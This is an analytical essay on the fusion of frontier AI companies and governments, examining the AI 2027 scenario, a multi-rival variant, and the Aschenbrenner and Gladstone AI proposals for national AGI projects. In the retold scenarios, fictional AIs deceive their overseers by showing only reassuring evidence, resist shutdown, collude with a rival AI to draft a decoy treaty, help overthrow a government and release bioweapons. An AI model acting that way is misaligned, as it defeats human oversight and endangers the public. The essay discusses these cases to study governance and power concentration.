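# Fusion of frontier AI companies and governments in scenarios of the transition to AGI

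## What fusion of AI companies and governments means, and why the separation matters

An AI company and a government are fused when the same people, or the same interests, decide for both, so that neither can refuse the other. For example, a company may want to release a new model that the government wants to use for intelligence work. If the two are separate, the company needs a licence from a regulator, and the government needs the company to sign a contract, from which the company's lawyers may strike out uses they will not allow. Either side can refuse, and the dispute that follows often ends up in court or in the press. If the two are fused, the company's chief executive and three ministers might sit on one committee that settles the release, the licence and the intelligence work in the same meeting. The licence and the contract may well still exist on paper, but nobody deciding on them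 has a reason to withhold them.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, and a transition scenario is a written account of how it might arrive and who ends up in control. Some scenarios are forecasts, while others are warnings or plans. Many include fusion; in AI 2027, for example, a joint committee of executives and officials comes to direct the most capable systems. Frontier AI companies are those that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. "Frontier" also has a narrower sense in policy writing. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) used it for highly capable general models that could pose severe risks to public safety, and acknowledged that their definition was too imprecise for regulators to use. Both senses cover mostly the same few companies, and the danger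 helps explain why governments are unlikely to leave them alone.

### How separation gives citizens leverage

Leverage is the ability to get something from a power holder by withholding what it needs, such as labour, taxes, votes or consent. An ordinary citizen has very little direct leverage over a frontier AI company, since one cancelled subscription makes no difference. Citizens can influence the company indirectly, by voting for legislators who write a law on AI, which a regulator then enforces and the company obeys or is penalised for breaking. Every step depends on officials who lose nothing when the company loses. In October 2026, Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence and head of a federal task force on AI, said Americans want to know that "the government is the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The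 government's claim to that role is weaker once it has money in the firms it polices. Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a think tank, argues in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* that a government that owns part of a firm may favour it over its competitors.

A separate company can also protect people from their government. A government that wants to use AI to watch its own population needs somebody to supply the model, and the supplier can decline or go to court. Fear of losing customers or engineers can be reason enough to do so. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to give up its limits on the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that keeps its products out of defence work. In August a California court held that one designation was unconstitutional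 retaliation for the company's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, under a different statute, by two votes to one, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought in late November that the full court would probably grant one. A company can therefore refuse the American government, though the penalty for doing so was still in dispute. Because the two sides disagreed and went to court, the company's limits and the government's objections to them are also on the public record.

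Both kinds of refusal help citizens only because the company and the state each need the public for something. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states have needed workers to run the economy and the administration, taxpayers, soldiers, and a population that mostly complies without force. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services, and those people can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence restrains governments more than elections do. Companies also depend on people. The Intelligence Curse, a series of online essays on AI and power, gives the example of Silicon Valley firms that do their engineers' laundry because the engineers could leave for a competitor. It argues that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring in taxes or profits and can affect who stays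 in power.

AI that does most of the work weakens the state's need for its people. Wages shrink, and so does the revenue from taxing them, so the state relies increasingly on what it collects from AI companies. Machines replace clerks, police and soldiers, and strikes are no longer a threat. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) find that consumption taxes could become the main source of revenue once AI displaces labour, but that these too may fall short when autonomous AGI systems produce most of the value and absorb a growing share of resources. A state that no longer needed workers might therefore still depend on consumers for some time, provided they had money to spend.

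The usual comparison is with rentier states, which live on oil or minerals instead of taxing their citizens. As a rough gauge, The Intelligence Curse compares corporate taxes, which made up 11.5% of the average revenue of OECD states in 2022, with oil, which brings in about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. The comparison is looser than some sources suggest, because citizens of rentier states fare very differently. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI by the token (the small unit of text that models process), says most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. But according to the online essays, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per head and, like Oman, one ruler since the 1970s, but its infant mortality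 in 2010 was still 109. Norway, a stable democracy before it found oil, did well. Resource income removes one reason to look after people, and what rulers then do depends on their institutions and on what they fear. The essays attribute Oman's welfare state to credible threats of revolt, and suggest that such threats would probably no longer work against a state with AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones.

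If citizens' labour and taxes no longer give them leverage, they are left with votes, courts, and the fact that the company and the state still need each other's permission. Fusion removes that need and may well weaken votes and courts. Separation gives citizens a chance to play one power against the other, but it does not necessarily protect them, because they may fail to use that chance. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy and the state can corrupt each other as easily as restrain each other, and that a state which distributes the wealth from AI to protect people from the companies gains economic leverage over those people.

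### The range of forms

Ordinary regulation is at the mild end of government involvement. Anderljung and colleagues describe three parts of it for frontier AI: safety standards, registration and reporting so that officials know what companies are building, and enforcement, possibly through licences. The company still decides everything the state doesn't forbid. Procurement makes the state a customer, and a large customer can shape the product through its contract terms.

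A small government ownership stake comes next. A golden share is a small shareholding that carries special rights, such as a veto or a board seat. The US government struck a deal for one in US Steel in 2025, and in 2026 several proposals would have given equity in AI companies to the government or the public.

A joint oversight body goes further, because company executives and government officials use it to decide together how an AI system is built and used. Meetings alone don't amount to this. In September 2026, executives of six technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump, who days later created a "Super Intelligence Force" under four officials. The executives and officials talked, but each side still made its own decisions. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, the accord seemed to have no legal force, and the announcement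 did not specify the new body's authority.

Soft nationalization is growing state control over a company through contracts, orders and conditions, without a transfer of ownership. In the United States, the government can issue such orders under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct private production for national defence. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how this control might grow. Officials first learn what companies are doing through reports and model evaluations, then gain a say over certain training runs and releases. The next steps are classified development work and government priority over computing hardware and power. A full takeover becomes a serious option only if all this fails or a crisis breaks out. Nationalization proper, the most extreme form of state control, transfers ownership of the company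 to the state.

Definitions of nationalization vary. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes all forms of it on free-market grounds, calls outright ownership "hard" nationalization and equity stakes and partnerships "soft" nationalization. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, also counts subsidies, export controls and dependence on government orders, and concludes that the nationalization of AI has already begun. That definition is so broad that nationalization would have begun in almost every strategic industry.

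The order of these forms is also a poor guide to how much control the state has. Kalash recommends a public stake whose voting rights are capped or suspended, held by a fund outside the ministries that regulate or buy AI. Such a stake would give officials less say than a single clause in a large defence contract. The Cairo Review argues more generally that custody of the models and authority over their release matter more than share ownership. Its example is China, where the authorities steer private firms through registration rules, procurement and the allocation of computing power, and so have little need to take them over.

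Companies can also move toward fusion by taking on the work of the state. A company-state is a chartered company that also governs, taxes or wages war, as the English East India Company did. No AI company is close to being one, but The Intelligence Curse predicts that a company whose AI could do everyone's work would hold economic power that only states have had. Cloud firms that host AI models already show smaller signs of taking on state work. In 2026, Amazon's cloud division reportedly warned US officials of a way around the safeguards on an Anthropic model, and the government then temporarily restricted access to the model. The Cairo Review describes such firms as possible "quasi-regulators".

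### Three tests

The name of an arrangement does not settle whether it is fusion. Three questions do better:

- Can the state refuse the company?
- Can the company refuse the state?
- Can outsiders see and contest what the two decide?

A right to refuse is less useful when the consequences of using it are severe, so each question has to account for those consequences. Outsiders are the courts, legislatures, voters, rival companies, staff and the press. Limits they impose are external checks, while limits that members of the ruling group place on one another are internal checks. If neither the company nor the government can refuse the other, the two have fused, and the question about outsiders then shows how far anyone else can still interfere. The same questions help distinguish fusion from three things that resemble it.

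| Arrangement | Can the state refuse the company? | Can the company refuse the state? | Can outsiders see and contest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contracting | Yes, it can buy elsewhere | Yes, it can decline the order | Mostly, through tenders, audits and lawsuits |
| Regulatory capture | Seldom, in the field of the captured agency | Yes | Partly, through other agencies, courts and the press |
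| Plain state ownership | Yes, it can replace the managers or cut the budget | No | As far as the legislature and auditors have access |
| Fusion | No | No | Only where external checks survive |

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency that should regulate an industry for the public comes to serve the industry instead. It can happen through lobbying or the exchange of staff between the agency and the firms. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence both state policy and public attitudes. Tobacco firms shaped the government's rules, but the government gained no power to run the firms, and the rest of the state could still act against them. Capture can be a step towards fusion, and it becomes fusion when the company also loses its power to refuse the government.

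Plain state ownership is the opposite case. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim recalls that Congress turned down Henry Ford's 1921 bid for the government's dam and factories at Muscle Shoals, and that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public body, later extended public control over hydroelectric power. Such a body cannot refuse the government that owns it and can dismiss its directors. A nationalized AI laboratory would be in the same position until its managers controlled something the state could not do without and could use it to get their way.

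A company that sells office software to a ministry is an easy case of separation. The ministry can refuse to renew the contract. Moving the files would cost money and annoy the staff for a year, but other suppliers exist. The company can refuse to build in a tool for reading employees' private messages, and would lose one customer among many. Outsiders can check the deal, since a losing bidder can challenge the tender and an auditor can ask about the price. This separation could still weaken without anyone planning it. If every ministry used the same product for twenty years, the state would find it much harder to refuse the company.

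A government would find it much harder to drop a sole supplier of military AI whose executives hold public office. Suppose that one company provides all the AI that a country's armed forces use for logistics, targeting and cyber defence, and that its chief executive is also deputy minister of defence. The law lets the state cancel the contract, but doing so would leave the forces without working systems, and the deputy minister advising on the decision would be the head of the company. A recusal rule, which keeps officials out of decisions about their own firms, would deal with the conflict of interest, but the colleagues who decided in his place would still have no other supplier to turn to.

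The company's ability to refuse the government is also weakened. Its board may vote against a military request, but the chief executive would then deliver that refusal to a ministry where he helps make the requests. If he has kept his shares, he benefits in both roles when the company agrees. Outsiders see little because the contracts are secret and there is no rival company to protest. Neither side has a reason to sue, so no judge reviews the contracts. A legislative committee with security clearance may be the only body left that can ask questions.

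The imagined case, in which one man is both the company's chief executive and a deputy minister, is hard to classify because he answers to different people in each post. Shareholders can remove him from the first, and the president can dismiss him from the second. If they can really use those powers, the arrangement is a grave conflict of interest that somebody can end. It is fusion if the president also depends on the company and the shareholders depend on the president's orders. Shared personnel alone are not enough to establish fusion. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's AI czar, but he served as a special government employee and, El Cronista reports, left when his term in that status ran out. The government could also deal with several competing AI companies. In the imagined case, a second supplier would probably protect the separation more than any ethics rule, because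 the state could then refuse the company even with the same man in both jobs.

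## A joint committee of executives and officials: the AI 2027 scenario

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) follow a joint oversight body from its founding to the point where it holds most of the power in the world. A fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI that surpasses people at everything, and the US government comes to run the project together with the company's executives. They wrote the story by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and started over many times. The story splits into two endings in October 2027. In the "race" ending, which they wrote first because it seemed the most plausible, AI kills nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, a committee of executives and officials keeps control of the AI.

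Readers can use the scenario to see which decisions lead to fusion, who has to agree to each of them, and what has to go right for the result to be tolerable. It is not evidence that a joint committee would form, or of how one would behave. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, say in their notes that the second ending was harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult start. The committee may therefore behave well because that ending required it.

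### From a defence contract to a committee

The process begins in late 2026, when the Department of Defense hires OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research under a flexible form of federal contract. AI 2027 says it specifies that form only to be concrete. By January 2027, only about 200 OpenBrain staff, 50 officials and a number of Chinese spies know what the newest model, Agent-2, can do.

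OpenBrain briefs the White House and the Pentagon because the executive branch is effectively the only body that can still stop it. Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential, and too poorly informed. The company also wants favours such as less red tape, help with security, a federal override of state laws and perhaps measures against its competitors. When those competitors ask in July for rules that would slow OpenBrain down, the President is already on the company's side.

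In AI 2027, someone in the US government raises nationalization as early as February 2027. The President's advisers, who come from the tech industry, argue that it would ruin a productive company, and he settles for stricter security terms in the contract. Chinese agents still steal Agent-2 and hand it to DeepCent, a fictional company at the head of China's national AI project. China's leader had already started to nationalize AI research in mid-2026, and within about a year of that decision the country's best researchers work in one collective under DeepCent.

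After the theft, the White House adds military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team. The contract soon requires security clearances, and the company sidelines or dismisses some foreigners, people with suspect political views, and staff who sympathise with AI safety and might talk to the press. By August the government is wiretapping employees. So contract terms and orders give the state a say in whom OpenBrain employs before any committee exists.

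The committee forms after a leak. In September, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4, an AI that does AI research better than any person, is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers did not intend. In October, someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House worries about misalignment, jobs, and a private company whose aims may differ from the country's.

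The White House amends its existing contract with OpenBrain, without a new law from Congress, to set up an Oversight Committee. Several government employees and the company's leaders sit on the committee and jointly manage the project. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs off after intense protests from employees. It then tells the public that OpenBrain had been out of control and that the government has now established oversight.

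The protest is the last time in the story that people inside the company make the government retreat. AI 2027 doesn't explain why it works. Most of OpenBrain's employees had been unable to contribute anything useful to the research since June, so a walkout would have done the project little harm. The government more likely retreated because the newspapers were full of the leaked memo and a public fight with the staff would have looked bad.

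### Two votes, two endings

The committee must first decide whether to stop using Agent-4. The worried researchers argue that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project depends on a system that may be working against it. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The chief executive, pretending to be neutral, proposes more safety training and better monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

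In the race ending the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and in the slowdown ending it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Two members switching sides would turn one result into the other. AI 2027 attributes the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' fear of misalignment. It doesn't specify how the executives and officials split, so readers can't tell from the vote which group would better restrain the other.

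In the race ending, the committee survives but loses its influence. A few quick fixes remove the warning signs. Agent-4's successor, Agent-5, is better at office politics than any group of people. It works out what evidence would alarm or reassure the committee and ensures that only reassuring evidence appears. When China offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, OpenBrain's leaders argue against stopping while winning, and the President agrees. The AI spreads through the government and the armed forces, and in 2030 it releases biological weapons that kill almost everyone.

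This can happen without anyone on the committee betraying anyone. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, notes in a short version on its website that the company leaders and senior defence officials who decide whether to slow down would both lose a lot of power by doing so. They also get their information from the same AI. Including officials adds little protection if they share the executives' interest in going ahead and are prone to the same errors.

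### The merger of the rivals

OpenBrain slows down to bring in several dozen outside safety researchers, shut down Agent-4 and train a weaker model whose reasoning people can read, and DeepCent catches up. In November 2027 the President therefore takes up an August contingency plan to move the trailing American companies' computing power to OpenBrain under the Defense Production Act (DPA).

He first negotiates with the heads of those companies, who want to keep some power and trust OpenBrain's safety record much less than OpenBrain does. They agree to support the plan in return for concessions, including places in the project. They file no lawsuits and accept token payments for their computers, and much of their staff moves to OpenBrain with them. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that resistance from these executives would have caused huge political and legal problems, and that bringing them in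 might be a way of buying them off. Because the executives consent, the scenario can leave open whether the DPA would really allow the government to go this far.

The President then uses the act to effectively shut down the AGI projects of the five companies closest behind OpenBrain and to sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The company's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. American companies together have about 70%, but the remaining 20 points are scattered over small sites, needed for critical uses or too hard to secure. DeepCent has about a fifth as much computing power as OpenBrain.

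Kokotajlo and colleagues call this a form of soft nationalization, but it is an unusual one, because the government closes five private projects and gives their main asset to a sixth company, which is worth $10 trillion by February 2028. Only the President and a handful of chief executives need to agree. Shareholders and customers have no part in the deal, and no judge reviews it because nobody sues.

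### The committee's rules

The merger leaves a group of ambitious people in charge of AI that may soon be able to overpower any opponent. The old model specification (Spec), the document that tells the AI whose orders to follow, was vague and seemed to put the company's leaders at the top. Some members of the group fantasise about taking over, and executives and officials can each use the other side as an excuse. An executive tells himself that he must act before the President secures the AI's personal loyalty, and the President could reason that nobody voted for the chief executive. AI 2027 also raises the possibility of secret loyalties, in which an AI seems to serve everyone but actually serves a few insiders. Nobody acts, because some have scruples and others fear that their allies would lose their nerve.

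The committee then writes down who is in charge. It now consists of five to ten technology executives, from OpenBrain and the companies it absorbed, and five to ten government officials, including the President. The full committee must approve any change to the Spec. It isn't clear whether this requires every member's approval or only a majority's. If every member must approve, any one of them could block a change. The Spec also prohibits the AI from helping with unapproved attempts to alter the goals of future models.

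An order from one of the project's leaders overrides an order from anyone else in the project, and an order the committee has formally approved overrides one from an individual leader. Under these rules, neither the President nor OpenBrain's chief executive can direct the AI against the committee's decision. The rules may not fully describe how decisions are made, however. In February 2028 the President has to choose between a deal with China and an attempt to win outright. He consults his advisers and the committee, then decides himself to try to win outright.

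The last rule lets every committee member, along with their staff and AI assistants, read the logs of all interactions with the models, so no member can get superhuman help in plotting against another without the others finding out. The rule exempts consumers' conversations to protect their privacy, and consumers have no access to the strongest models anyway.

These are sensible internal checks. The committee's members don't trust one another, so they have arranged that a company executive and a cabinet official can each see what the other asks the AI to do. But the rules give no court, legislator or independent auditor a right to read the logs, and the checks would not flag a plan that all the members liked.

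### The election of 2028

In March 2028 the Vice President is running for president, and the public mostly wants AI development to stop. By then OpenBrain has Safer-3, which could be the best campaign adviser in the world. The committee's members support different candidates, and because of the logs none of them can secretly get campaign advice from it.

The committee members argue about what to allow. Some say a sitting government should be able to ask which policies people want, since that helps the public as well as the government's chances of re-election. Others answer that the same is true of any candidate, so all candidates should have the same access. The committee eventually gives equal access to the two major parties.

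AI 2027 gives two reasons why the committee keeps the election fair. Some members are idealists, and there is an implicit threat that somebody will blow the whistle. Members expect Congress, the courts and the public to react badly if the committee is seen to choose the next president. This fear deters them from giving a candidate an open advantage, and the log rule makes a secret one impossible. No other part of the slowdown ending so clearly shows an internal and an external check working together. The internal check might have achieved little alone, because by September the committee contains the President and several of his allies but few supporters of the opposition candidate. Such a committee could have dropped equal access if it had not feared the reaction outside. AI 2027 says only that enough members vote to keep the election fair.

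In May the President announces that superhuman AI exists, and OpenBrain releases a smaller version of its newest model, Safer-4, to the public. The model has an instruction to improve public sentiment about AI, and nobody tells the public about it. The administration benefits if people feel better about AI. Equal access for the two campaigns does not remove this advantage, because the instruction affects voters directly.

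The Vice President trails badly in March but is five points ahead by September. AI 2027 credits a greater release of information, a slower arms build-up and a peace treaty with China, and doesn't claim that the instruction decided anything. No one on the committee exposes the instruction. The threat of whistleblowing protected the parties from each other because each had friends on the committee who would have complained. But all the members had a stake in AI being popular, and none of them would complain on the voters' behalf.

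When people at campaign meetings ask the Vice President who controls the AI, he refers, without details, to a group of national security experts and technocrats. His opponent wants Congress to control it instead of an unelected committee. The Vice President says that Congress would be much too slow. This mostly satisfies the public, and he wins the election easily.

### What becomes of the committee

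The slowdown ending then brings an age of plenty. Diseases disappear, and a basic income supports people who have lost their jobs. Inequality grows enormously, but even the richest tycoons rank below the tiny group that controls the AI. The government runs a superintelligent surveillance system that mostly targets real crime. Everyone has an AI adviser that tries to answer honestly, "except on certain topics", and the AI's skill at public relations defuses a lot of dissent.

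Much of the peace depends on a bargain that few people know about. In July 2028, Safer-4 and China's DeepCent-2 negotiate directly and divide the resources of space between them. They also draft a decoy treaty for the public. The White House receives a full and accurate account of the negotiations, while China's leaders hear only the decoy version from an AI that they wrongly trust. Around 2030, that AI helps overthrow them. The Chinese government has more formal control over DeepCent than Washington ever has over OpenBrain, but that control is useless once the AI is working for itself.

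The main text leaves the Oversight Committee in place, and an appendix discusses who will rule. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the committee can't indefinitely hold all the hard power while leaving democratic politics mostly alone. People would eventually understand how much power it has and demand that power back. The committee would then have to give it up or use the AI to subvert democracy, in which case it could probably keep its power for good.

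AI 2027 presents both outcomes as plausible. The committee might surrender power if some members prefer a world where power is widely spread. Those members could alert Congress or the press when others plot against democracy. Congress could do little against a united committee with AI throughout the government, the economy and the army. But if the committee is split, the AI won't serve only one side, and Congress regains real influence. Members who don't want to defend the undemocratic position in public might then give way. Control could pass to Congress and then possibly to the public.

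The committee's membership is also a reason it might seize power. Some members have no moral objection to doing so, and they can purge colleagues who do or buy them off with small concessions. Others may have broken the law on their way up and fear what superintelligent investigators would find if power were shared. The AI also makes a seizure easy, since it can propose nonviolent strategies with very little risk of failure. The committee could even keep elections and steer public opinion so that it always agrees with them.

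AI 2027 suggests that the struggle would probably have taken place already in 2028, because Safer-4 could have foreseen it. By 2030 the committee's members probably know whether their hold on power is secure, even if nobody else does. The public would experience the prosperity shown at the end of the story in either case, at least for a while, and could not easily tell which was the case.

### Whether this is fusion

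The first committee, in October 2027, is a borderline case of fusion. The government can end its contract with OpenBrain, but the company's American rivals are months behind, and dropping it would give China the lead. The dispute over the chief executive shows that the company can still resist to some extent. Outsiders have considerable influence. A leak set off these events, Congress issues subpoenas, and public pressure helps to produce the vote to slow down.

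After the merger, neither side can refuse the other. The state has no one else to turn to because it has shut down the alternatives. The executives can still vote against a proposal, but they do so as members of the committee, and no separate company management remains that could decline a government request. OpenBrain's board of directors does not fill that role either. AI 2027 mentions the board to illustrate how little the company's human staff understand of what their AI is doing.

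It is harder to say how much outsiders can still constrain the committee. Elections go ahead, and the threat of exposure influences at least one important decision. But voters don't know who sits on the committee, what the public model has been told to do or what the treaty with China really contains. Exposure is a weak check because it depends on an insider deciding to talk, and it gets weaker if the members come to agree with one another. The enlarged committee is a case of fusion in which a few external checks remain, though the committee could remove most of them.

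### What the authors think of it

Kokotajlo and colleagues prefer the vote to slow down over the vote to race, but they do not present the slowdown ending as a plan, and they say they do not endorse many of the choices in either ending. They write that the slowdown ending needs luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles". Kokotajlo and Lifland also say they hope none of it happens.

The AI Futures Project clearly objects to the result of the merger, though it does not single out the merger itself for criticism. It calls the outcome a "takeover" by the committee, and adds that the committee thankfully uses its power in a way that is largely good for the world. Among other lessons, it concludes that a small group in full control of superintelligence could seize total power, and that secrecy will leave little oversight of the few executives and officials who make the pivotal decisions.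 In the appendix on who rules, it also describes the spread of control from the committee to Congress as progress, reasoning that a larger group is more likely to include people who care about outsiders.

Another appendix lists safeguards against a seizure of power, and the committee in the story falls short of most of them. The appendix suggests openly stating the principles by which an AI chooses the advice it gives, whereas the public model in the story has an undisclosed purpose. It also suggests sharing some capabilities with broad groups so that no faction is far ahead. The committee does this for two political parties but leaves the public with a smaller model. Another safeguard is to have many people monitor any use of especially powerful capabilities. The shared logs allow some of this monitoring, but only by the committee and its staff. The appendix also proposes training AI to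 follow the rule of law and, in a genuine constitutional crisis, either to stay out or to obey its best reading of the law. The ranking of orders in the Spec does not meet that need, because it concerns which leader the AI obeys.

### Variants: a divided committee and three close rivals

The original story shows the committee arguing but never breaking apart. A comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, under an essay about a chief executive who seizes power through AI, suggests writing up several cases, including a power struggle inside a small group like the Oversight Committee. The list also includes a president in place of the chief executive, two or three rival companies of similar strength, and milder methods of control such as privileged access to the AI or a biased Spec. The milder methods may be the more realistic danger for a joint committee, because members could agree to give themselves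 better advice than anyone else gets without feeling that they had carried out a coup.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) develops the case of several rivals into a full scenario. OpenBrain has two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, that are only one month behind it, whereas in the first scenario the other companies trailed by three to nine months. The new scenario also assumes a somewhat more competent government and an Agent-4 that resists being shut down.

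Close competition changes what the state can do. After a NeuroMorph model causes four deaths in a hospital, Congress passes a law that requires the companies to give the Department of Energy their models for national security testing. When the memo about Agent-4 leaks, the President orders OpenBrain and Elaris to let their models test each other. The results are ambiguous, but the public gets a redacted report and some congressional committees the full one. The President then orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down, which he can do partly because the country has another model nearly as good. On the three tests, the state can refuse its leading company, and outsiders see some of the reasons.

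The three-way competition ends in October 2027, when Elaris and NeuroMorph merge voluntarily. In November China pulls ahead, and this time the President uses the DPA against the former leader, selling most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, whose model looks more trustworthy. The White House then creates an Oversight Committee of government employees and company leaders to make all the decisions that matter for national security. Close allies later receive seats with limited votes on a defined set of high-stakes decisions, which gives some foreign governments a say they never had in the first story. Even so, the government has again concentrated its best AI in one company and put a joint committee over it. The two scenarios come from the same group and share many assumptions, so their agreement on this point is weak evidence of what will happen. It does show that people who had thought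 about the question at length judged that three close rivals would not be enough to keep company and state apart in an emergency.

### The scenario and events so far

The first committee meets in October 2027, so none of its history was predicted to happen by October 2026. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the timing as close to the team's single most likely guess, with median forecasts somewhat later, and in 2026 the AI Futures Project still counted 2027 among the leading possibilities. At the start of that year, it also observed that several companies were competing for the lead, which the original scenario did not predict. Frontier companies handed over much of their coding to AI during 2026, roughly as in the scenario, while people continued to direct the research.

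Relations between the companies and the government have moved faster than in AI 2027, and far more publicly. In the scenario, OpenBrain's first direct defence contract comes in late 2026 and attracts little notice. In reality, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was already public early that year. The voluntary accord and the Super Intelligence Force followed that autumn, but neither created a committee on which executives and officials vote together.

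In AI 2027, the heads of five companies give up their projects for token payments and a share of power, and none of them goes to court. Anthropic filed lawsuits over the loss of defence work alone. One company's conduct in a smaller dispute doesn't establish what five would do in a race with China, but it makes the rivals' unanimous consent look like one of the least likely steps in the plot. Without that consent, the President would have had to force the merger through despite legal challenges from the companies.

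## Government-run AGI projects and nationalization

In AI 2027, the government gets involved late, when one company already leads, and it gets a single national project only by using the Defense Production Act to shut down that company's rivals. Several other writers want or expect the state to lead from the start. Their plans differ over who owns the project, who manages it and who holds the model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of that file and enough computing power can run the model, so possessing it may matter more than legal ownership.

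### The Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on controlling superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at every task, until the company dismissed him in 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay predicting that the US government would be running a national AGI effort, which he called "The Project", by 2027 or 2028. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, an article in The New Atlantis, says he "both calls for and expects" a new Manhattan Project.

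He expects the state to step in because he thinks AI will become dangerous quickly. Models have improved steadily with more computing power and data, and if that trend continues, superintelligence could arrive before 2030. Along the way, frightening demonstrations or actual attacks would alert the security agencies. According to the summary in *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), proposals that look outrageous today, including outright nationalization, would then reach the President.

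His other reason is the risk of theft. According to *AGI as National Security*, a set of unsigned notes on the essay, he worries about the weights and the research secrets behind them, and thinks AI companies protect both about as well as a "random startup". *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by RAND, a research institute, that stopping a determined state from stealing weights may be impossible without government assistance. That finding supports giving the companies guards and counterintelligence, but it doesn't show that the government has to run the research.

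Readers disagree about whether The Project amounts to nationalization. According to the notes, Aschenbrenner envisions a relationship like the one Boeing or Lockheed has with the Pentagon, with companies merging "voluntarily" into the national effort. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a critical essay, calls it the largest peacetime industrial nationalization in American history. The notes are more accurate about ownership, since Boeing belongs to its shareholders, but the essay is more accurate about control, because Boeing competes with Lockheed for contracts while the merged companies would have no American rival at the frontier.

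Aschenbrenner says he believes in the private sector and would almost never favour heavy government involvement. He makes an exception for AGI partly because he trusts the constitution, writing that "American checks and balances have held for over 200 years". It is reasonable to prefer a president, who has to deal with courts, Congress and elections, to a chief executive who answers to a board and investors the public didn't choose. But the historical record is weaker evidence than it looks, because the government depended on its people's labour and taxes throughout those 200 years, and The Project would build the technology that could end that dependence.

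### Gladstone AI's plan

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that works on AI and national security, accept much of Aschenbrenner's forecast but reject his confidence in the constitution. They write that the checks American democracy depends on "simply fall apart in the face of superintelligence". In their view, a political appointee with a four-year term who happened to be overseeing the project might hold more power than any leader in history, and could use the AI to deceive or persuade the people supervising him.

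They have just as little faith in the executives. One researcher told them that the chief executive of a leading AI company, whom they don't name, would be among the worst people to run a government project. They then asked several others who had worked with him, and most broadly agreed.

Harris and Harris based their plan on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists. They conclude that if one department is to oversee a national project, it will probably have to be the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, secure sites and nuclear materials. The department could sponsor a consortium of federally funded research centres to supervise the project. But most of the specialists, including some inside government, thought officials would be bad at running such a project from day to day. Harris and Harris would therefore limit the government to high-level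 supervision and to closely monitoring security, control of the AI, and the chain of command. The AI companies would supply the expertise as partners.

Cost leads Harris and Harris to the same conclusion. They put the big cloud companies' infrastructure spending for 2025 at $300 billion, almost a fifth of federal discretionary spending, and expect a secure national project to need considerably more each year. Investors would therefore keep paying for better models and receive profits from any that the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security, control and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund. The companies could split the revenue according to their market values at the time of a merger. Harris and Harris concede that this carries a real risk of regulatory capture.

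Harris and Harris base their proposed chain of command on the one for nuclear weapons. Major decisions might need independent approval from several people, and some mechanism would have to check the instructions that operators give the most dangerous models. Controlling the use of a superintelligent AI is harder than guarding a missile because its operator can ask it for anything, while a missile crew can only choose a target and launch. Overseers would talk to researchers directly, because some companies use their policy staff to filter what officials hear. Researchers would have whistleblower protection and a duty to report problems. Harris and Harris leave most other details open, including how many people must approve a decision and how to remove a compromised leader.

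Parts of the plan also work against the accountability they want. They favour "no-year" funding, which the project could carry over from year to year, and acknowledge that Congress gives up some of its power over a budget by granting it. They prefer remote sites partly because local records and freedom of information requests could reveal secrets. Both choices make sense as protection against Chinese spies, but they also make it harder for American legislators and journalists to find out what the project is doing.

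Much of the evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and heavy redactions hide parts of the argument. Outsiders can't easily test the claim that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company, though a good deal of the argument's urgency depends on it.

### Control by degrees

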